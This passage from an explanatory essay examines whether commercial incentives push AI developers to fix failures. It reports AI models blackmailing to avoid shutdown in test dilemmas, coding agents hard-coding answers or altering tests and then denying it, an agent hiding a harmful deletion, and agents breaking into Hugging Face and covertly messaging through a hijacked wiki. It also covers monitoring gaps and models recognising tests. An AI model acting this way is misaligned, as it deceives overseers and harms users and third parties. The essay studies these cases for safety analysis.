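Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce the harm, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April update is a partial exception. Many of the people who mocked its answers on social media weren't the ones being flattered, so public reactions can reveal a flaw that raises users' ratings.

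### Whether a fix reaches similar failures

Once a developer knows about a failure, it can train the model on examples of better behaviour. The examples cannot cover every situation, so the developer depends on the model to generalise from them. Otherwise, the training fixes the failure only in situations like those in the examples.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses this problem with an economic model. A trainer chooses some situations and prescribes what an agent should do in them. The agent obeys in those situations and partly adjusts its preferences, which it then follows everywhere else. The trainer generally does best to overcorrect. Suppose a chatbot overrates all work by two points on a ten-point scale, and training on business plans only partly corrects its general standards. Teaching it to mark business plans a little too harshly could make its verdicts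 on essays more accurate.

But a very flexible agent might become harsh about business plans and keep flattering people about everything else. Gao and Wolitzky show that if any such pattern of preferences is possible, the trainer can no longer gain from the wider effects of training and should focus on fixing the situations it trains on. Their result is theoretical, so only experiments can show which kind of agent a language model resembles.

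*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments, run at Anthropic on older Claude models. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it then blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

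| Extra training | Tokens | Average misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas and explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

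Training on tens of millions of tokens of good behaviour in nearly identical situations removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Examples in which Claude also reasoned about its ethics worked much better. But Kutasov and colleagues found, using automated audits, that training on dilemmas resembling the tests had not reduced misbehaviour in other situations. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect with those tests without making it much rarer in general.

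The advice examples looked much less like the tests. In them, the user rather than Claude could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude only had to give good advice. This training matched the best result on the original tests and produced the best overall score in the separate audits. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19%, so shifting the dilemma from Claude to the user achieved little by itself, and the quality of the advice mattered far more.

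The researchers also looked for the cause of the original failure. Almost all of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of conversations in which it had no tools, such as the ability to send an email, but in the fictional dilemmas it could act through tools. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the exercises did not require using the tools. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Both fixes worked in situations very unlike their training examples, so they come closer to repairing the underlying fault.

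Anthropic had already used the narrower approach in products it sold. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which came after Anthropic had improved its safety training. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments. It does show that a model with a narrow fix can score very well on the tests and reach customers while still misbehaving in other situations.

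A repair can take less training than a patch. In this case the better fix needed about one twenty-eighth as much training text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas. Much of the effort probably went into working out what that text should contain. Anthropic could tell that this fix was better only because it had audits separate from the training. A company that checked only the reported failure would have had no reason to keep looking once the score for that failure approached zero.

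### Different results from different models

The methods that worked on Claude may not work on other models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on training a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before teaching it to reason through problems. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training. In more realistic tests, the two kinds of documents led to similar scores. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the improvements from their documents survived later training. The two teams used different models and documents, which may explain the difference.

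Earlier training can also change what a model learns from a correction. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical training in how to behave but adopted different values in new situations, because the researchers had first trained them on different documents about their intended values. The same fix for the same failure could therefore carry over to new situations in one developer's model but not in another's.

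Seven months after the Claude experiments, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement and not a measured failure rate, but it is a criticism of Anthropic's methods by one of the company's own researchers.

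It is also becoming harder to check whether a correction has fixed the cause of a failure. Lindsey reports that newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers who read a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore see its behaviour improve without learning why. The interpretability team is developing ways to look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity.

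Developers are getting faster at producing fixes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. Claude improved the target scores for all ten without making the models less capable. Those scores alone do not show whether a fix extends beyond the behavior tested, since Sonnet 4.5 also scored very well on tests for blackmail while continuing to misbehave elsewhere.

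## How leading AI developers have handled failures since 2025

A handful of companies make the most capable AI systems, and these companies have large safety teams and rivals who watch them closely. Customers can see some of the systems' failures, such as code that doesn't work. Other failures happen during training, or in agents that only the company's own staff use, so customers don't encounter them. If the economic theory holds for these companies, they should fix the failures customers can see faster than the internal ones.

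### Coding models that cheat on tests

Programmers check code with tests, which run it and compare the results with the right answers. A coding model can write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. For example, if a shop wants a program that calculates postage and its tests cover three parcels, the model could write one that recognises those three and returns their prices. The program would pass every test but couldn't price any other parcel. Researchers call this reward hacking because developers train models by rewarding them for passing such tests.

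Before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it knew that the model sometimes hard-coded a test's expected values or altered the test itself, typically after several failed attempts at a real solution. It disclosed this in the system card and released the model with partial fixes, but programmers soon complained of the same behaviour in their own projects. In May 2025, the Claude 4 system card reported that this kind of hard-coding was 67% less common in Claude Opus 4 and 69% less common in Claude Sonnet 4 than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on average across the company's own tests.

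Three months is fast, as the theory would predict, because the people affected were paying customers who could read the code, show one another what the model had done and switch to a rival.

Cheating can also benefit a developer, because it raises scores on the public benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models sometimes cheated, for example by looking up published solutions. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. A buyer who relied on the overall pass rate would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half.

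Kouremetis then tried the easiest correction, telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The instructions were only a partial fix, because some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure, and four models cheated more when told not to. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the results for individual models are rough.

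More than a year after the Claude 4 release, cheating was still common. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. When asked, most did not admit it. AISI used another model to search the transcripts for cheating, and it treats its counts as minimums because that model can miss cases.

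Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Of these, 1,566 concern agents that did more than the user wanted, 217 concern reward hacking, and 45 concern tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, but they show that customers notice at least some of the cheating.

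### Gray Swan's tracker

Since 1 December 2026, buyers have been able to compare how often different models' agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The security start-up Gray Swan measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent's user got the space, but the deletion harmed the other team.

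| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
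| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A developer can still sell a model that cheats in more than half of its runs, so customers must not be punishing cheating strongly. OpenAI's scores suggest that the problem is largely fixable on tasks like these, yet demand has not forced every rival to fix it. Some buyers may accept more cheating for a lower price, and others may not have known about it, because work that passes its tests looks finished. A programmer who reads every line will catch a hard-coded answer, but a company that leaves agents to run unattended may not find out until something breaks. The sales at risk, R, depend on how many customers read the code that closely.

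The differences within companies are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash models are Google's cheaper line, though, so their size may explain part of the gap. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that he hoped the tracker would start a "race to the top" on safety. Scoring the companies at the bottom of the table again would test that hope, much as the second face-analysis audit did for IBM and Microsoft.

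The test has only 25 scenarios, each worth up to four percentage points of the average. A score of 4.1% could come from a model that cheats almost every time in one scenario or occasionally in many, and customers would need different safeguards for each case. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its exact rank is uncertain, but a margin of that size is too small to explain the difference between its score and Grok's.

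A small set of scenarios can also miss a problem. If a model cheats on one in a hundred kinds of task, 25 kinds chosen at random have a 78% chance of including none that it cheats on. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but they could still train on similar tasks, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail tests. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

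OpenAI, whose model tops Gray Swan's table, did less well in other tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release than the table's top model, took unauthorised action more often than two older OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity tests. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity to see what the model would attempt. The two results are compatible, since a model that is honest about office tasks can still act recklessly in a hacking exercise.

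A company that fixes cheating in single agents may also see it return when it deploys them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents still cheated.

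A test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes this ability as increasingly common in leading models. It has already caused a dispute about whether a correction worked. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

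### Failures that only insiders can see

Customers cannot complain about what happens during training or among the agents a developer uses for its own research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less outside scrutiny than company accounts or food supply chains.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has had more access than most. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR has also repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

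Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in the previous report. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, unknown misalignment across many situations. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

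Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its own report. The company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and once left agents unmonitored while they had access to sensitive resources. It also let grading influence the model's written reasoning, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Customers could not have discovered any of this, so a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to publish it. The disclosures therefore count against the most cynical account of commercial incentives.

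In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

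Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had found and corrected its hidden faults. Jurkovic and colleagues also based their review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they called the review relatively lightweight.

Earlier in the year, outside reviews had led Anthropic to revise its risk reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic had sent three weeks after the first. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed the original and revised versions of a report on the risks of AI automating AI research. More accurate reports help outsiders judge a company, but they do not fix problems in the model itself.

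Anthropic has an early warning threshold for when AI greatly speeds up AI development. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

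### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July, when it could no longer have kept the incident secret by staying silent.

OpenAI apparently responded more slowly when the victim was less able to draw attention to the problem. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, sometimes posing as its administrator. The public learned of this only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months. TechCrunch reported in October that new cases of agents exceeding their instructions had emerged every week or two since late August.

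OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice, once to answer questions about its data and once to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out that the first set was incomplete. METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The inquiry covered what the agents had done but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, so the published findings do not show whether those remedies would prevent a similar attack.

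Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Slower training delays the next product, which is a commercial disadvantage in a close race. In October 2026, METR tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found gaps. OpenAI has since widened the system's coverage.

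Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for similar incidents among its own models, and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

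The fourth case is the best example here of outside inspection exposing a hidden failure. Anthropic had already made a sincere and fairly large search but overlooked an incident from seven months earlier. The company found the incident itself, without METR pointing it out, because having to hand over complete records made it look again.

Anthropic and its critics disagreed about the cause. In all four cases, an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the test to the open internet while Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the letter, which the company later walked back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei,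 agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The cause affects the remedy, because disconnecting the test stops only that route to real systems. If the model was also too willing to attack anything it could reach, the same tendency could reappear elsewhere.

AI failures have begun to create legal costs for developers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

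These cases raise L in the inequality, but they also strengthen the incentive McGregor described to keep no record of harm. A regulator can ask for documents like Anthropic's account of its four incidents. An investigator with a right to see everything would weaken the incentive to avoid keeping records, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying quiet.

### Evaluators inside the companies

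On 15 October Anthropic announced a voluntary arrangement that gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's, with company laptops, office space and internal tools (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. It argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors, so trusted outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

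The right to publish matters as much as access, and it has varied from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; it made no redactions |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
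| METR's resident team at Anthropic, announced October | Similar to an employee's | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, announced November | Within an agreed scope for each | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

METR's residents can publicly discuss whether a redaction was justified, as long as they do not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

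METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, and METR disclosed which important evidence it had to leave out, but readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control, so evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

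Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough to deliver bad news. Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR had acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, a power banks do not have over their examiners.

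Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found loopholes in AEF-1, an industry standard for independent evaluation. For example, the standard does not cover pending job offers, and it cannot stop evaluators from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

Funding raises a similar concern. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and gives no funder control over its findings. Even so, a finding that publicly embarrassed either company could upset employees whose donations make up a large part of Transluce's revenue.

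METR's recent record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. It published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic in October and November, one of them in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR softened other conclusions, although it said that those in the October review did not change during Anthropic's checks.

Resident evaluators raise the chance of discovery, q. But q multiplies L + R, so a hidden failure becomes costly only if customers, courts or regulators respond once they learn of it. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can embarrass a company but cannot fine it or order it to stop. Suppose a resident team finds that a developer's monitoring misses half of its agents' rule-breaking. Fixing the monitoring may pay for itself if the report leads to a subpoena or costs the developer a large contract. If nobody responds, the developer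 has no more financial reason to fix it than before.

Anthropic's values might lead it to put safety ahead of revenue. In October Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticisms by listing safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to the release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had criticised, among other things, a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei listed were expensive, but thinks that other considerations, some of them not public, forced the company to make several of them.

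## Whether the incentive to correct would weaken as AI grows more capable

Commercial pressure has produced some quick corrections in AI. A pessimist could accept this and still expect the pressure to fail as AI systems improve, for the following reasons:

1. Companies have mostly corrected failures when the harm was visible, traceable to them and costly to them.
2. More capable AI will fail in ways that are harder to see or trace.
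3. It will earn more money, so a company will lose more by withdrawing a flawed system.
4. Customers and governments will depend on it more and will find it harder to give up.
5. Competition between developers will sharpen, so a company that stops to fix a flaw will fall further behind.
6. Some failures will do more harm than any company could pay for.
7. Companies will therefore correct failures less often where the harm is greatest.

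In the inequality for when a correction pays, hidden failures lower q, higher earnings and greater dependence raise K and G, and the limit on what a company can pay caps L. But a product that earns more also has more sales to lose, which raises R. More capable AI could therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to correct, depending on which terms change most.

### Whether cost drives correction

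The case histories and repeat audits mostly support the claim that companies correct what costs them money, with exceptions such as Google's verification of its advertisers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes the same pattern in older industries. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early airlines all competed at the expense of safety. Customers and workers could not easily judge the danger, and the companies did not bear the full cost of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, argue that this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies bear that cost.

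Narayanan and Kapoor's main AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and open, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped decide which companies succeeded. Four companies are too few to prove this. Tesla, which they also call aggressive, now runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.

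Waymo has continued to make visible corrections. In June 2026 it recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving after malfunctions there, Noema reports. Earlier, Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, and officials in Austin reported more incidents after a software update, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. The officials could tell that the update had not fully worked because anyone can see a car pass a school bus.

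Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the ranking of posts causes and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media. So they agree with the pessimist that markets can fail to correct harm, but disagree about whether regulators will have time to step in.

### Whether failures would be harder to see

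*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), an essay by an AI alignment researcher, describes several ways people can test a design, fix every fault they see and still miss the serious ones. In one example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers still run into the same faults.

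Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same weakness. It rewards a model for answers that look good to people, which removes some faults but also favours any fault that people tend to overlook. A company that measures success by complaints or ratings can train its model to produce fewer visible faults and sincerely believe the model has improved.

Sometimes people do not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works and never thinks to ask whether it could become a bomb. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to last for decades to reveal the damage to people's health.

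As AI takes on work that fewer people can judge, more of its products will be what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after using them. The makers of these products will lose fewer sales when the quality is poor. For example, suppose two AI advisers watch a rival army make gunpowder, and only one tells a medieval lord that the powder will explode. The lord knows too little to tell which adviser is right.

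Wentworth also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on goals that are hard to measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is clear within weeks. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote produces no such clear result to learn from. A police force that improves by trial and error may learn to reduce reports of crime instead of crime itself.

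One reply is that feedback varies in speed and clarity, and people can often improve it. Alignment researchers, for example, could not directly test whether a very capable model would report everything it knew, so they turned the question into a puzzle in which some people proposed methods and others looked for counterexamples. Researchers who study a model's internal activity are also trying to make hidden faults visible enough to fix. Wentworth's essay shows how the feedback cycle can fail, but it does not estimate how often it will.

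Events since 2022 support both sides. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make a model flatter users, but the public noticed the worst version within days. Newer models write out less of their reasoning and more often recognise tests, which makes their faults harder to find. But Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised attacks. A person reading one transcript a minute, full time, would need about 4,000 years to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep making deception easier to detect, partly because developers can examine a model from the inside.

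More capable AI makes some failures harder to find, but it also makes searching for them cheaper. Where only the developer holds the records, finding failures also depends on its willingness to search, and the law may give it reasons not to.

### Whether a flawed system would be worth more

High earnings discourage a correction only if the correction interrupts them. If a coding agent earns $500 million a month, withdrawing it for two months to repair it would cost the company $1 billion in earnings, compared with $20 million for a weaker agent that earns $10 million a month. If engineers can repair the agent while it stays on sale, its earnings do not affect the decision to repair it.

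OpenAI kept the March version of GPT-4o, rather than return to an earlier one, because of the March version's technical improvements. The more a new model improves on the old one, the more a company loses by going back.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast industries should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous, when people learn about the danger over time. In the model, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. A firm that does not bear all of the damage has too little reason to wait. A rule applied equally to every sector helps but is generally not enough. The model covers adoption rather than repair, but a company deciding whether to suspend a flawed system weighs similar gains and losses.

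### Whether people could still walk away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because both needed them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them well.

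Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to correct AI failures to weaken in small steps. A firm that insists on close human oversight becomes slower than its rivals, so it hands more decisions to AI or loses business. People stop training for work that AI will soon do, so fewer of them are able to take it back. As wages fall, people have less money to withhold from a company that harms them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits depends less on its citizens and more on the companies it is supposed to regulate.

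These steps would affect almost every term of the inequality. K would rise because nobody could easily replace the system, R would fall with people's spending power, and L would fall if governments became less willing to punish. S, the cost of losing staff who object to a flaw, would fall too, because a company that has AI do its work has fewer employees who could resign or talk to a journalist.

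*Gradual Disempowerment* describes possible mechanisms but does not measure them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If a serious accident or public anger interrupted that progress, people might recover some influence before losing most of it.

Part of what could weaken the incentive to correct failures already exists. The people harmed by Arkansas's home-care algorithm and Australia's Robodebt scheme could not switch to an alternative, though neither system was very capable. More capable AI could put more people in that position if public bodies and large employers come to rely on it.

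Users who depend on a model may also oppose a correction, as some did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model. Narayanan called such personality changes "a whole new switching cost", according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. GPT-4o's flattery could harm some of the users who objected, so OpenAI risked losing customers by protecting them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that dependence on AI will grow slowly where mistakes are costly. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Chatbots spread rapidly, and 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

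Those figures predate agents that can work alone for long periods. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption by customers also does not protect against failures at AI developers. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so caution by hospitals and banks would not have prevented it.

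### What developers say about competition

In 2026 several people who run or work for AI companies, and who know how much a delay costs, asked governments to limit what those companies may do.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that laws requiring companies to be open about risks were no longer enough and that the most capable models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do. He added that the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged developers to negotiate among themselves a framework that outsiders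 could verify, saying their race was moving faster than safety research.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, though Amodei still opposed a general pause. At the end of that month, Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

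These proposals fit the claim that competition discourages caution, because a company that could slow down alone with little disadvantage would have less need for a rule that also bound its rivals. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down also fits this claim.

Critics suspect another motive, regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the suspicion some support. It examined rules that OpenAI had proposed in June and found that they specified the override of state laws much more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess companies. OpenAI would have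 gained relief from state laws before much of what was supposed to restrain it existed.

Both motives may be present. Regulatory capture better explains why a company would want to override state laws than why it would ask for a delay to its own next model. There is less reason to suspect the employees of seeking capture than their chief executives, though many employees probably own shares. But asking for a law requires little sacrifice until a legislature passes it, so the requests are weaker evidence than a company's decision to accept a delay.

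Competition can also speed up corrections when buyers can see which product makes more mistakes, as the face-analysis audits suggest. Developers compete on speed and ability partly because customers can compare those qualities more easily than they can compare safety.

### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

Suppose an AI system has a flaw with a 0.001 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society should want the developer to pay for a $0.5 billion fix that removes the risk. But a developer with $100 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.1 billion. It would refuse the fix even if a court were certain to hold it liable for all the harm.

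The developer would have enough reason to pay for the fix only if it stood to lose more than $500 billion. Several technology companies are worth more than that, and their shareholders could lose the whole value in a disaster, so the limit on losses affects smaller developers most. It would affect larger ones too if the fix were more expensive. A $0.9 billion fix would still cost less than the expected harm, but it would make financial sense only for a company with more than $900 billion to lose.

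Good intentions would lead leaders to pay for the $0.5 billion fix only if they valued a dollar of other people's losses at more than 40 cents. The employer with the faulty screening software needed to value it at little more than one cent. The threshold is higher here because the fix is more expensive relative to the expected harm. If the fix cost $0.15 billion, five cents would be enough.

Two changes could make the fix worthwhile without making the developer any richer.

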